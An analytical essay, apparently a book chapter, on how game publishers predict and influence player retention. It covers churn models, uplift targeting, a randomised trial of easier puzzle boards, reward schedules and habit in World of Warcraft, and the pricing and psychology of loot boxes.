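The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a model when few people quit. In Wooga's farming game Monster World, 352 of 7,709 high-spending players quit, so a model could be right 95% of the time by predicting that nobody would. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen quitter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stayer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

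*Churn prediction for high-value players in casual social games* (Runge, Gao and colleagues, 2014) compared methods on two Wooga games, with scores between 0.76 and 0.93. The yes-or-no version of the Age of Ishtaria model scored 0.96, and *Prediction of Player Churn and Disengagement Based on User Activity Data* (2020) reports more than 0.99 for an online strategy game. Even a model that ranks players well can produce many false alarms. If 46 of 1,000 players will quit, as in Monster World, a model that flags 80% of the quitters and 10% of the stayers will flag about 37 quitters and 95 stayers, so nearly three-quarters of the players it flags were going to stay anyway.

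Predicting when a player will quit is harder than predicting whether they will quit soon. Periáñez and her colleagues scored their survival curves by the average squared gap between the predicted chance of still playing and what happened, so lower scores are better. Their model scored 0.158, while a single curve for all the whales, which ignored individual differences, scored 0.199. The company's records of each player's habits therefore reduced the error by only about a fifth.

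Recent models use newer techniques but have much the same difficulties. *PPDL* (2026) describes work that applies transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to players who have just installed a game and have few records. It also criticises most deep-learning models for treating churn as a yes-or-no question at a fixed cut-off, much as Periáñez and her colleagues had criticised older ones. *CognitionNet* (2025) describes an effort at a card-game platform to predict which keen, skilled players would keep playing, cut back or disappear. It was hard to get a standard model past 60% accuracy. The model relied mainly on the time since the last game, the size of the stakes and the player's winnings, and included little about how she played. Three-way accuracy and AUC aren't comparable, but the difficulty makes sense because players who are all still enthusiastic have not yet shown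 the decline on which most forecasts depend.

### Free currency for players about to leave

Runge and his colleagues tested whether Wooga could act on its predictions. They looked at players in the top 10% by spending and counted anyone who did not log in for 14 days as having quit. They randomly assigned players to three groups. In one, the company sent free game currency to high spenders the model predicted would quit. In another, it offered the currency only after players had been inactive for 14 days. The control group, a fifth of the players, received nothing.

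According to an account of the test on Game Developer, about 11% of the players contacted early clicked on the email, compared with 2% of those contacted after they had left. For Facebook notifications, the rates were 18% and 4%. But the gift made no significant difference to quitting or spending. The churn rate rose in every group during the test, ending at 11.4% for early contact, 11.1% for late contact and 10.3% for no contact.

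The Game Developer account comes from a company that sells churn predictions, and the company claims a benefit based on the same numbers. Churn rose by 52% in the control group, from 6.8%, but by only 36% in the early-contact group, from 8.4%, which the company describes as a 30% reduction in new churn. Much of that gap comes from the different starting points. In percentage points, the rises were 3.5 and 3.0, and the final rates did not differ significantly. The test also doesn't prove that gifts are useless, because if about 6,500 people took part, as the company estimates, it could easily have missed a difference of one or two percentage points.

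Runge and his colleagues concluded that a publisher can keep such players only by "remarkably changing their gameplay experience" before they leave, and that steering them to another of its games may work better. People who are tired of a game may not want more of its in-game currency.

### Who will leave and whom a company can keep

A forecast of quitting estimates what will happen if the company does nothing. To decide whom to help, the company also needs to know what would happen if it did something. The effect of an intervention on a player is the difference between these two probabilities. Invented numbers show how the ranking can change:

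| Player | Chance of quitting if left alone | Chance of quitting after a gift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has already taken up another game | 90% | 89% | 1 point |
| Is stuck on one level | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Plays contentedly but dislikes messages | 5% | 8% | −3 points |

A company that targets the players at highest risk of quitting would send its gift to the one who has moved on. It would do much better to send it to the player who is stuck, and it should leave the contented player alone. A company can't observe the same player's chance of quitting both with and without the gift, because she either gets it or doesn't. It has to give the gift to a random selection of players and compare similar people with and without it. Marketers call this uplift modelling.

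*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to show that the customers most likely to leave are not necessarily the best ones to target. Ascarza recommends choosing customers by how sensitive they are to the intervention, regardless of their risk of leaving. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes an experiment at a subscription retailer that had been targeting customers with low retention scores. Customers with very low scores reacted badly to messages meant to keep them, perhaps because the messages felt intrusive. Choosing customers by the predicted effect of the messages instead raised retention by 2.35% relative to the old policy, with fewer messages.

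A company can also aim for profit instead of retention. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by how much an intervention would change their chance of leaving and their later payments, minus its cost. This made campaigns more profitable in two field experiments. It is still hard to identify which customers will respond. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analysed marketing experiments on nearly half a million customers and found that about two-thirds of the variation in responses came from differences between customers that the company's data did not capture. Customers also responded less after repeated exposure, and their responsiveness recovered slowly.

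Targeting players by effect brings a publisher closer to influencing them, because it selects those whose behaviour is easiest to change, whatever their reason for responding.

### The trial of easier boards

The game in the trial is a free puzzle game much like Candy Crush Saga. Players match pieces of the same colour to pass levels in a fixed order. They lose one of five lives each time they fail, and regain one every half hour. After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, a "gate" blocks the way for five days. Players can replay old levels while they wait, or pay coins worth about $1 to go through at once. They can also spend coins on new lives and on "extras" that make a level easier. Everyone starts with 70 free coins and can buy more with real money.

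The company had a financial reason to keep its puzzles hard. Across the first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend money during a round on levels that took more attempts (a correlation of 0.55). But those levels also lost a larger share of the players who reached them (0.88). The company expected easier puzzles to keep more people but earn less from them.

Its new system used a simple rule instead of a trained prediction model. Every midnight, it counted the rounds each player had played in the past seven days. Anyone who had played fewer than 20 got easier boards for the next 24 hours, and players with lower counts got even easier ones. The mildest change made pieces of the same colour 20% more likely to appear together and special pieces 10% more common. For people who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100% and 45%. A player who returned to 20 or more rounds a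 week got normal boards again.

From June 11 to August 3, the company tested the system on players who had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. It assigned 41.8% of them at random to the new system and gave the others normal boards however little they played. Ascarza and colleagues analysed the records of 329,999 people. Half of them had played no more than two rounds in the week before they entered the trial, and a quarter had been away for at least 16 days and would already have counted as lost under the ten-day rule from Age of Ishtaria.

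The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because afterwards each player's difficulty depended partly on how much she had played since joining the trial.

| First day of the trial | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Played on within ten minutes, with lives left | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| Came back the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
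| Came back within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Some of the 1.25 extra rounds arose because players who win more lose fewer lives, so the game makes them stop less often. But the share of players who kept playing also rose by 2.1 percentage points, even though this measure excludes those who had run out of lives. Lives also make it hard to explain why players were more likely to return the next day, since a full set regrows in only two and a half hours.

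The gap in total play widened over time. Within a month, players in the group with easier boards had played about ten more rounds and on about one more day than the others, roughly 20% more, and had reached an average of level 44, compared with 42. This comparison is also sound because it includes everyone assigned to each group. It measures the effect of the whole month under the new system, with its changing difficulty, rather than the lasting effect of a single easy day.

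Spending rose too, against the company's expectations. On the first day, players with easier boards used extras in 2.0% of rounds, compared with 2.3% for the others, because they needed less help. Both groups spent real money in about 0.13% of rounds. But the players with easier boards played more rounds, so purchases rose from 57 to 69 per 10,000 players. More people playing for longer is enough to explain this increase, even if nobody became more willing to pay.

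Ascarza and her colleagues estimate that the system earned an extra seven or eight cents per player over 30 days, about four-fifths from purchases and the rest from advertising. Columbia Business School misreports these shares in its summary of the research as increases of 79% in purchases and 21% in advertising. At the average purchase price of $4.21, the extra spending amounts to one or two more purchases per 100 players, so nearly all players could have continued to spend nothing.

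When given easier puzzles, players who had bought something before level 20 brought in more than twice the average extra revenue, although their playing time rose no more than other players'. The effect on purchases was 55% stronger for players who were one standard deviation further than average from the next gate. Players who had failed their current level many times increased their play more than most but brought in the least extra revenue of the groups examined. A publisher that targeted by expected revenue would therefore favour past spenders over stuck players, who had the most obvious use for an easier board.

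As with EA's difficulty system, the results don't show whether personalisation mattered, because the trial had no group that received easier boards regardless of how much they played. It also didn't include people who played 20 or more rounds a week, some of whom might have found easier boards dull.

### Paying to get past a gate

The finding closest to a change in what players want concerns the gates. An easier board makes an extra less useful, but it doesn't shorten the five-day wait at a gate. Yet among players stopped at a gate, those with easier boards paid real money to get through in 0.124% of rounds, compared with 0.105% for the others, and used coins in 0.63% of rounds, compared with 0.55%.

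The difference in real-money payments is small, at 19 more per 100,000 rounds, and uncertain, since the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from about 2% to 34%. Its *p*-value is 0.025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40. Ascarza and her colleagues highlight this result using a threshold of 0.03, but they used 0.01 for their other first-day results. The coin result is much stronger statistically, but it may not reflect any new desire, because players who need fewer extras have more free coins left when they reach a gate.

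Players may have paid because getting through the gate had become a better bargain. A dollar opens the next 20 levels, which take about 54 attempts to pass at a win rate of 37% and about 39 at 51%. A player whose tastes hadn't changed could reasonably pay at the higher win rate but not at the lower one. This would not count as a change in preferences, because the options differ.

She may also misjudge what she is paying for. The system eases the boards less as she plays more, and restores normal ones once she has played 20 rounds in a week. If she judges the coming levels by the ones she has just won, she will expect them to be easier than they are. She would then be paying because of a mistaken belief that the hidden adjustment helped create, and telling her the rule might be enough to stop her from paying.

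Ascarza and her colleagues put more weight on momentum, arguing that players who have just made a lot of progress feel a stronger desire to continue. In the game's records, people who paid at a gate had passed more new levels that day than people who didn't. That pattern alone doesn't show that momentum led them to pay, because people who like the game and have a free evening would both pass more levels and be more willing to pay. The randomised trial strengthens the case because it increased progress by making puzzles easier for randomly chosen players. Even so, the momentum could be a brief increase in desire that is gone by the next morning.

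The remaining possible explanation is that the easier game changed which players reached a gate. The company randomly assigned boards to all players, but it didn't randomise who reached a gate or how many rounds they played there. Easier boards may have brought in people who would otherwise have given up at level 37. If these people were unusually willing to pay, the average would rise even if no individual became more willing. If they were unusually reluctant, the figures would understate the true effect. The researchers say their results held up when they controlled for past activity and analysed subsets of the data. These checks make this explanation less likely, but they can't adjust for differences in willingness to pay that the data don't record.

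Some players were presumably already waiting at a gate when the system first eased their boards, so the easier boards can't have brought them there. It would help to compare only players who were waiting at that point. The company could count how many people in each group paid, rather than how many rounds they paid in, so that the heaviest players don't dominate the result. While waiting, these players could win replays of old levels but could not advance. If those with easier boards still paid more often, the pleasure or excitement of winning would be a better explanation than progress. To test whether preferences changed, the company would also have to offer both groups the same boards beyond the gate and tell them the boards were the same.

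### Enjoyment, and play after the boards return to normal

Ascarza and her colleagues leave open whether players returned to normal difficulty would behave like those who never had the easier boards, or would do worse because they had had less practice at hard ones. The trial did return some people to normal boards when they reached 20 rounds in a week, but these were the people playing most, so we can't infer from their later behaviour how players in general would respond. The trial therefore shows that people played more while an easier game was available whenever their activity dropped, but not whether the habit would have lasted without it.

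Nobody asked the players whether they enjoyed the extra rounds or regretted them. Columbia Business School says that the approach increases enjoyment, but the trial recorded only play and spending. The researchers take a drop in play as a sign of less enjoyment, and they suggest that a burst of progress counteracts this. That may well be true of many people who were stuck. But people can also play less because they have started a new job or decided to spend their evenings differently, and the midnight count does not distinguish them from players who were stuck.

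Mi and Gao, whose system responds to falling playing time, did ask players about their experience. If a player's time keeps dropping over repeated attempts at one challenge, the software treats the challenge as too hard and makes it easier. If her time keeps dropping from one challenge to the next, it treats the game as too easy and makes it harder. It mostly changes things like an enemy's speed or the odds of a lucky hit, rather than the player's visible abilities, so that she won't notice.

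The volunteers in their test played games in seven genres, each in three versions. One had no adjustment, one changed the overall skill of the computer-controlled characters, and one used the full system. Each person played each version for two weeks, in a varied order. The full system did best on both playing time and the questionnaire, followed by the simpler adaptive version and then the fixed one. The questionnaire covers immersion, presence, flow and absorption, so the scores suggest that the volunteers were more caught up in the games as well as playing for longer. But a person can be absorbed in a game and still wish afterwards that she had stopped earlier. The volunteers had also agreed to a six-week schedule, so the study is a poor guide to people who can delete a game whenever they like.

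## Reward timing and habit in World of Warcraft

The trial of easier puzzles could not show whether people would keep playing more after the boards returned to normal. Research on reward schedules and habits comes closer to an answer. A reward schedule determines when, and how predictably, a game gives rewards. Yulia Nevskaya and Paulo Albuquerque examined both reward schedules and habits in a 2019 study of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game in which players gain levels and equipment through hours of play.

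### Schedules for pigeons and players

The psychologist B. F. Skinner discovered the importance of reward schedules around 1930, when he was running short of food pellets for his rats. Until then, a rat had earned a pellet every time it pressed a bar. Skinner began to reward only the first press after a minute had passed, and to his surprise the rats pressed more. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) later reported on about 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of pigeons pecking for food. It describes four basic schedules. A ratio schedule gives a reward after a certain number of responses, while an interval schedule rewards the first response after a certain time. In either case, the number or time can be fixed or can vary around an average.

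John Hopson, then a psychology graduate student and amateur game designer, brought these ideas to game developers in an essay. Hopson (2001), in *Behavioral Game Design*, gave an example of each schedule in a game and described how people usually respond to it:

| Schedule | Example in a game | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | An extra life after every 20 kills | A long pause, then a burst of play until the next reward |
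| Variable ratio | An extra ship after about 20 kills, with the exact number random | Steady play at a high rate |
| Fixed interval | A bonus item that returns 30 minutes after the player collects it | A pause, then more and more frequent checks |
| Variable interval | A bonus item that may return at once or in an hour | Steady play at a lower rate |

Hopson attributes the pauses to the player's incentives. On a fixed ratio, the first kill after a reward never earns another, so the player has little reason to start again. The more kills the game requires, the longer she pauses, and at some point she may not come back. A variable ratio removes the pause because any kill might bring the reward. Hopson therefore recommends it to designers who want people to play hard. Loot boxes, the random rewards that many games sell, use the same schedule.

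Hopson advises designers who want people to play "forever" to make sure players always have a reason to act, such as preventing a loss. In Ultima Online, an early online role-playing game, players who owned houses had to visit them regularly or the houses would start to decay. Hopson points out that this costs a developer little, since it keeps people coming back without new rewards.

Schedules also affect what people do after the rewards stop. On a ratio schedule, according to Hopson, they carry on at a high rate for a long time before gradually giving up. Some of this persistence could come from what the player knows rather than from strong desire. Suppose each kill has a one-in-20 chance of producing a rare sword, and the publisher secretly removes the sword. After 60 kills without one, the player still can't be sure it's gone, because a run that long happens by chance about 5% of the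 time. If the game had always given a sword on every 20th kill, she would have noticed the first time it failed to appear. She therefore persists longer under the random rule, even if she wants the sword equally under both.

Ferster and Skinner measured the rate of responding, and they thought that reward schedules could explain many changes that earlier psychologists had attributed to motivation or emotion. One of their pigeons shows why the rate is a poor guide to desire. The bird worked on two schedules in turn, each with its own signal. One required 275 pecks for food, and the other rewarded the first peck after five minutes. During the 275-peck schedule, the bird at one point stopped pecking for about 80 minutes. When the experimenters switched to the five-minute signal, it pecked more than 300 times before the five minutes were up, which was more than the other schedule required. Its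 appetite can hardly have changed that much at the moment of the switch. Likewise, if a player fights more monsters after a designer changes the timing of rewards, that alone doesn't show that she wants the game more.

Hopson, who later became head of user research at the game studio Bungie, thinks that both enthusiasts and critics have exaggerated the power of reward schedules. In *10 Years of Behavioral Game Design with Bungie's Research Boss* (2012), Hopson compares them to a coffee shop's loyalty card, which offers a more tangible reward than most games do but which nobody considers irresistible. Developers who assumed that a good reward structure could replace fun have generally been wrong, because their games had to compete with others that offered both. Hopson also notes that designers were giving out random treasure for years before anyone told them it was a variable ratio schedule.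 Hopson considers such rewards ethical if the designer believes that players will have more fun pursuing them, which is a kind of enjoyment test based on the designer's opinion instead of the player's.

### The habit-stock model

A schedule describes how rewards affect play while they last. To predict what happens afterwards, economists use the idea of a habit stock, which grows with use and decays over time. Allcott and colleagues used a model of this kind in their experiment on phone use. In a simplified form, it has two equations:

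*s*<sub>t+1</sub> = *ρ*(*s*<sub>t</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub>)

*x*<sub>t</sub> = *a*<sub>t</sub> + *λs*<sub>t</sub>

Here *x* is the hours a person plays in week *t*, and *s* is her habit stock at the start of that week. The first equation adds this week's play to the stock and carries a share of the total, *ρ*, into the next week. In the second, each unit of stock adds *λ* hours of play, because past play makes a further hour worth more to her. The term *a* covers everything else that affects how much she plays, such as her free time, the price and any current reward.

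Suppose *ρ* = 0.5, *λ* = 0.4 and *a* = 6. A player with a stock of 10 then plays 10 hours a week, which keeps her stock at 10. The publisher offers double points for one week, which raises *a* from 6 to 11.

| Week | Reward | Stock at the start | Hours played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Double points | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | Normal | 12.5 | 11 |
| 4 | Normal | 11.75 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Normal | 11.2 | 10.5 |

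In week 3 her options are the same as in week 1, but she plays an hour more. The extra play then shrinks by 30% a week, so a researcher would find a clear effect soon after the event but none a year later. Whether a preference change seems lasting therefore depends partly on when someone measures it. If the double points never ended, her play would climb from 15 hours to 18.3, because each week's extra play would add to the stock for the next.

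The equations do not specify what the stock consists of. Allcott and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including things people learn, connections with friends that weaken when neglected, and cues that set off automatic behaviour. A friend waiting online changes the player's options, while a craving that starts whenever she sits down at her desk is a change in the player herself. The stock can make another hour of play more attractive and also make her life as a whole better or worse. The full model has a separate term for this second effect, but the researchers could not estimate it from their data.

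### Simulated rewards and limits in World of Warcraft

World of Warcraft charged subscribers about 50 cents a day, however long they played. Its publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, therefore had less reason than a free-to-play company to maximise playing time and more reason to keep people subscribed. Nevskaya, a marketing researcher, first tried the game at 7 p.m. and next noticed the time at 4 a.m., according to *Olin researcher uses World of Warcraft to explore screen addiction, solutions* (Miller, 2019).

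The data came from a program that logged on to the game's server every five to ten minutes and recorded which characters were present, their levels and their locations. Nevskaya and Albuquerque analysed a random sample of 402 players and nearly 15,000 sessions, or about 37 each, and built a model of how people decide when to start and stop playing. *A Continuous Time Model of Product Usage* (Albuquerque and Nevskaya, 2012) describes an earlier version, which explains these decisions by a player's own motivation, the game's features, the rewards on offer and past play. Past play matters through habits triggered by cues. The later study found signs of habitual gaming in more than two-thirds of the players, averaging 100.8 minutes in every 24 hours.

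Other causes of repeated play can look like habit under this method. Somebody who played last night is more likely to play tonight, perhaps because last night's session strengthened the habit, but perhaps because she loves the game or is on holiday this week. A statistical model can allow for some of these differences between people and between weeks, but only an experiment that changes how much randomly chosen people play can rule them out. Playing with friends also makes habit harder to isolate. In *Making the Online World Less Addictive*, an account of their research for INSEAD Knowledge, Albuquerque and Nevskaya report that long-term players in guilds (groups that play together) were up to 20% more active than those who were not. Guilds could make people play more, but keen players could also be more likely to join them.

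The researchers used the model to simulate three changes to the game. One delayed rewards, so that players had to play for more hours to earn them. Another limited everyone to two hours a day, similar to the limits some governments have set for young players. Both changes shortened sessions, reduced the time people spent in a "habituated state" of heavy play, and lengthened subscriptions. In Miller's summary, changing the rewards and limiting sessions together would earn the company more money while players spent a smaller share of their time on the game. This is because people would get through the game's content more slowly and so stay interested for longer.

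Hopson also predicts that players will pause when the next reward is far away, and warns that a player who stops may leave for good. But in a subscription game, a pause can be harmless or even useful, because a player who logs off for the night with a goal still ahead of her keeps paying.

The third change was an occasional message showing players how long they had been playing and suggesting a break. In the simulation, it lengthened subscriptions but did not moderate play. According to Nevskaya, the message may arrive before players have had enough, while they are in a "hot habit state", so they soon come back. The published accounts differ on session length. Miller reports shorter but more frequent sessions and a significant rise in total playing time for a large group of players, while INSEAD Knowledge reports longer sessions of intensive play.

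All of these results are predictions from a model, not findings from an experiment in which Blizzard slowed rewards or capped play for a random group of subscribers. Players who reach a compulsory limit might resent it, open a second account or switch to another game, and records of ordinary play contain little evidence about how many would. The modeled changes are also fixed, so the study doesn't address the effects of adapting rewards to each person.

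Nevskaya calls the result "a win-win outcome" for the company and its customers. The company gains if the predictions are right, but whether customers gain depends on how they feel about playing less. Some would be glad to have more free time. Others may have wanted a particular reward and would now pay for six months to get what used to take four. They would play less each day and subscribe for longer, as the model predicts, but be worse off. The data include no player reports that would distinguish the two groups.

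Publishers could also use this kind of model to increase play. WashU Olin's *World of Warcraft offers clues to marketers* describes earlier research in which the pair found that most players responded to rewards they earned in the game. The researchers offered companies a model for setting the size and timing of those rewards to maximise engagement.

### What remains after a reward ends

Experiments outside games have tested more directly whether a temporary reward leaves a habit behind. A good test compares people whose reward has ended with similar people who never had one.

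In *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023) studied about 9,300 children in India who were learning to read English with an app called Freadom. They randomly assigned 138 schools to a reading contest or a control group. In the contest schools, the app showed a ranking of the children by stories read, and the top 1,000 would receive six books each. Children in these schools read an average of 3.1 stories during the contest, compared with 2.1 in the control schools.

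Over the 12 weeks after the contest, with no prize to win, children from the contest schools read 75% more stories than the others. The percentage is large because hardly anyone was still reading. The averages were 0.70 and 0.40 stories per child, so the contest produced about one extra story for every three children, though the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice that size. The gap also shrank, from about 0.045 stories per child per week in the first four weeks to about 0.015 in the next eight, as the habit-stock model predicts.

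Agrawal and colleagues think the result shows that the contest strengthened the children's own motivation to read. They had worried that it would do the opposite, because earlier psychologists had found that a reward can weaken a child's interest in an activity for its own sake. But children who had practised more might have found English stories easier. After the contest, they also visited the app's ranking page more than twice as often as the others, so some may still have been competing.

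Allcott and colleagues instead paid people to use six phone apps less, and part of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped. Their estimates imply that the effect of a temporary change shrinks by a little over a third every three weeks. The six apps didn't include games, but participants named games among the nine kinds of app they most wanted to use less.

Allcott and colleagues also used the habit-stock model to estimate how much of people's use of the six apps came from poor self-control. Their tool for setting time limits had reduced use by 24 minutes a day in its first three weeks. They assumed the tool removed all temptation, then calculated how far use would fall if temptation never returned. Less use today would weaken the habit tomorrow, so the reduction would grow to 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes a day that people had been spending on these apps. Most of the other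 assumptions they tried gave larger figures.

The 31% is therefore a predicted long-run effect that nobody observed. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt it, because the effect of the time limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks. If a habit wears off as people use their phones less, the effect should have grown. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

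A bank in Latin America accidentally tested what happens when rewards are removed. Its app gave customers spins of a prize wheel, raffle tickets and scratch cards for logging in, paying bills and repaying loans on time. When a software licence lapsed, these features were unavailable for 50 days. Palazzolo and Blanchard report in *Game Over?* that logins fell by 20%, free bill payments by 18% and on-time loan repayments by 31%. Customers had not caused the lapse, so the rewards had evidently been causing some of the logins and payments.

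People have to pay bills with or without a prize wheel, and many of these customers would have used the app anyway, so the remaining 80% or so is not a measure of habit. Measuring habit would require knowing how often they did these things before the rewards began, or how often similar customers did them without rewards. Annoyance may also have caused part of the drop. Hopson's essay describes chimpanzees that worked happily for lettuce until one of them got a grape. When its next reward was lettuce again, it threw the lettuce at the experimenter. If customers reacted similarly, they might have used the app less during the 50 days than if the bank had never offered prizes.

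### Whether tastes or only experience changed

On Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are stable, the double points did not change the player's preferences. Her accumulated experience grew, but the rule linking that experience to her hours of play stayed the same. Similarly, someone who takes piano lessons then gets more from an hour at the piano. In 1988, Becker and Kevin Murphy extended this approach to addiction with a model in which people know that using something today will make them want it more tomorrow and take this into account when they choose.

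Part of this disagreement is only about how to describe the change. If a person's "experience" can include anything that has happened to her, then any change can count as a fixed taste combined with new experience. On this view, a woman who disliked games all her life and now plays for six hours a day has always had a taste for playing six hours a day after a history like hers. A claim this broad that tastes are stable rules nothing out. It also doesn't affect the definition of preference change used so far, which includes acquired habits.

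Becker and Murphy's assumption of foresight can be tested, however. Allcott and colleagues told participants about the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who planned ahead would start cutting back at once, because a weaker habit would make it easier to earn the money later. With full foresight, their model predicts a reduction of about 16 minutes a day. Participants cut back by about two minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period. They cut back more in the first half, soon after the announcement, but planning ahead should have had the least effect then because the payments were furthest away.

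When asked in advance, these people correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after the payments ended, and if anything they overestimated how long the effect would last. They seem to have understood the habit but given it hardly any weight in their decisions. However, participants who received neither payments nor time limits underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they had been using the apps.

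At least for phone use, this counts against the idea that people choose their habits as they might choose piano lessons. The evidence comes from volunteers in one experiment, and the estimate that they took account of only about 10% of the future habit is imprecise. People might also plan carefully for a career or a cigarette habit but not for a few weeks of phone use. Still, games are much like phone apps in that both offer short sessions at any hour, and one more session seems like a small commitment.

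The result matters most for endorsement. If people fully considered the habits they were forming, a player who decided to join the double-points event would also be deciding to become somewhat keener on the game. A publisher could then treat her later play as chosen in advance. But if she gave the habit almost no weight, she chose only to join the event. In the numerical example, she agreed to play five extra hours for the points, and the habit then led her to play 3.3 more over the following weeks. She might be glad of those later hours or regret them, but she did not consider them when she accepted the offer.

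## Loot boxes and later gambling

A habit can bring a player back to one game without changing what she wants elsewhere. The transfer test is whether a want has spread to other activities. For commercial games, the main evidence comes from loot boxes. Paying for a random reward resembles placing a bet, so researchers have asked whether people who buy loot boxes are more likely to start gambling.

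### What a loot box costs

A player buys a loot box with money or in-game currency, and an animation reveals the contents, which may help her win or only change how her character looks. Estimates of how many games sell loot boxes depend on which games are counted. *Better than industry self-regulation* cites the European age rating authority's figure of 2–3% of console and PC games, and a figure of 36% from researchers who looked only at the most-played PC games on Steam.

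Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*, reproduce the odds that the shooting game Apex Legends shows its players. Every pack contains at least one item of "rare" quality or better, and 7.4% of packs contain a "legendary" item, the top quality shown. If each pack is an independent draw, the average number a player must open to get her first legendary item is:

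1 / 0.074 = 13.5 packs

If a pack cost $1, that would come to $13.50, though many players would pay much more or less. The chance of still having no legendary item after *n* packs is 0.926<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 50% after nine packs and 21% after 20. A player who has opened 20 packs without success can still expect to spend another $13.50.

A player who wants one particular legendary item has to spend far more. If there were 50 legendary items, all equally likely, she would need 676 packs on average. She can't work this out from the game's stated odds, which cover each level of quality but not each item.

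### Buying on a mistaken belief

Hiding the odds of the best prize makes people willing to pay more, even when the prize is money. Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024), in *What drives demand for loot boxes?*, asked people how much they would pay for simple lotteries. One lottery gave a 1% chance of 100 coins, a 9% chance of 10 coins and a 90% chance of nothing, so a ticket was worth 1.9 coins on average. Some participants saw all these odds. Others saw only that they had a 10% chance of winning either 10 or 100 coins. Anyone who assumed the two prizes were equally likely would have valued the ticket at 5.5 coins.

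Another group saw the full odds along with the five best results from 400 draws. With a 1% jackpot, about four of those five would normally be jackpots. The researchers told participants how they had picked the results, so the sample gave them no new information about the odds. Hiding the odds and showing selected wins each raised the average price people would pay by about 45%, and the two together doubled it. People in these groups also overestimated their chance of winning the top prize. Once the researchers adjusted for those beliefs, the differences in price were no longer significant.

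An extra test complicates this explanation. The researchers hid the odds from some participants and showed them selected wins, but also gave them an unbiased account of the results and warned them that the two prizes were not equally likely. These participants became less optimistic about the top prize, yet on average they were still willing to pay as much. So correcting a belief may not undo its effect on spending.

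In an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues with 802 participants, some acted as sellers and chose how to present a lottery. Sellers chose a misleading presentation more than 80% of the time and charged more for it. Buyers were willing to pay up to six times what a lottery was worth.

The experimenters removed the animations, the characters and the game itself, so these results show that presentation alone can raise demand. But a mistaken belief can raise spending by itself, so the results don't show that presentation gives people a taste for gambling.

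### The items or the act of opening

Even when players know the odds, they may be paying for either the item or the excitement of opening the box. Many players interviewed for *It's the Attraction of Winning That Draws You in* described a thrill as the box opened, but much of it came from hoping for something good, so it is hard to separate the two motives by asking players.

Amano and Simonov (2024), in *What Makes Players Pay?*, tried to separate them using records of 2.5 million players of a Japanese mobile puzzle game. Its loot boxes contained characters that helped players win puzzles. A box normally cost five coins, or about $3.40 at a common price for coins, though players earned 93% of their coins by playing. Just 1.5% of players bought 90% of the coins sold for real money. The game displayed the odds before each purchase.

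Players opened loot boxes about as often late in the game as early on. In the early stages, one or two boxes raised a player's chance of winning a puzzle by one percentage point. In the late stages, when players already had strong characters, the same gain took 50 to 60 boxes. If players only wanted useful characters, they should have opened most of their boxes early on.

The boxes' random contents also provided a natural experiment, since luck decided who got a strong character. Most players were more likely to go back to the puzzles after a lucky draw, as would be expected if they wanted the character in order to use it. The big spenders reacted much less, and those who already had a good collection were just as likely to open another box whatever they had drawn.

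Amano and Simonov then estimated how much of a loot box's value came from the usefulness of its contents. The rest, which they call direct value, made up 97% of the total for the big spenders and about 10% for everyone else. About a third of the big spenders' value came from an extra pull towards opening one box straight after another. Part of this pull may reflect planning, because players saved coins and then opened several boxes at once.

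The gap between 97% and 10% depends heavily on how far people had progressed in the game. At stage 5, usefulness made up 94% of the value for ordinary players and 22% for big spenders. By stage 50, it made up less than 7% for both groups. Most ordinary players never got that far, so their overall figure comes mainly from people who still needed better characters.

Direct value also includes whatever the model cannot explain by success in the main puzzles. The game had 2,009 characters, and some people may have enjoyed collecting them. Special events made up more than half of all play, but the model leaves them out, so a character that was useful only in events would count towards direct value. Consistent with this, players who took part in more events had a stronger estimated taste for opening boxes. In simulations, changing how much the contents varied had much less effect on revenue than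 changing the difficulty of the puzzles, which would be surprising if big spenders mainly wanted a riskier gamble.

Amano and Simonov warn against treating their estimates as measures of welfare, since direct value could reflect either entertainment or trouble stopping. Ibnat (2024), in *In-Game Lotteries Discussion*, a comment from the US Federal Trade Commission, raises the same question about how to count the big spenders' apparent gains. Amano and Simonov's model also holds each group's tastes fixed, so it can't show whether the big spenders already loved opening boxes when they started the game or came to love it by playing.

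### Why random boxes pay

Loot boxes can be profitable even if buyers care only about the items and understand the odds perfectly. In *Loot Box Pricing and Design*, Chen, Elmachtoub and colleagues model a seller who doesn't know which items each customer likes. They compare "unique" boxes, which never contain an item the customer already owns, with "traditional" ones, which may.

As an invented example, suppose a game has 100 outfits, whose values to a player are spread evenly from $0 to $10. If the publisher sells the outfits separately at $5 each, she buys the 50 she likes best. She pays $250 for outfits worth $375 to her, a gain of $125. If the publisher instead sells unique boxes, which contain a random outfit she doesn't already own, for just under $5, each box is worth about $5 to her on average, so she keeps buying. She ends up paying nearly $500 for outfits worth $500 to her and gains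 almost nothing. Randomness helps the publisher because her likes and dislikes average out across the boxes, so it can charge close to her average value without knowing which outfits she likes.

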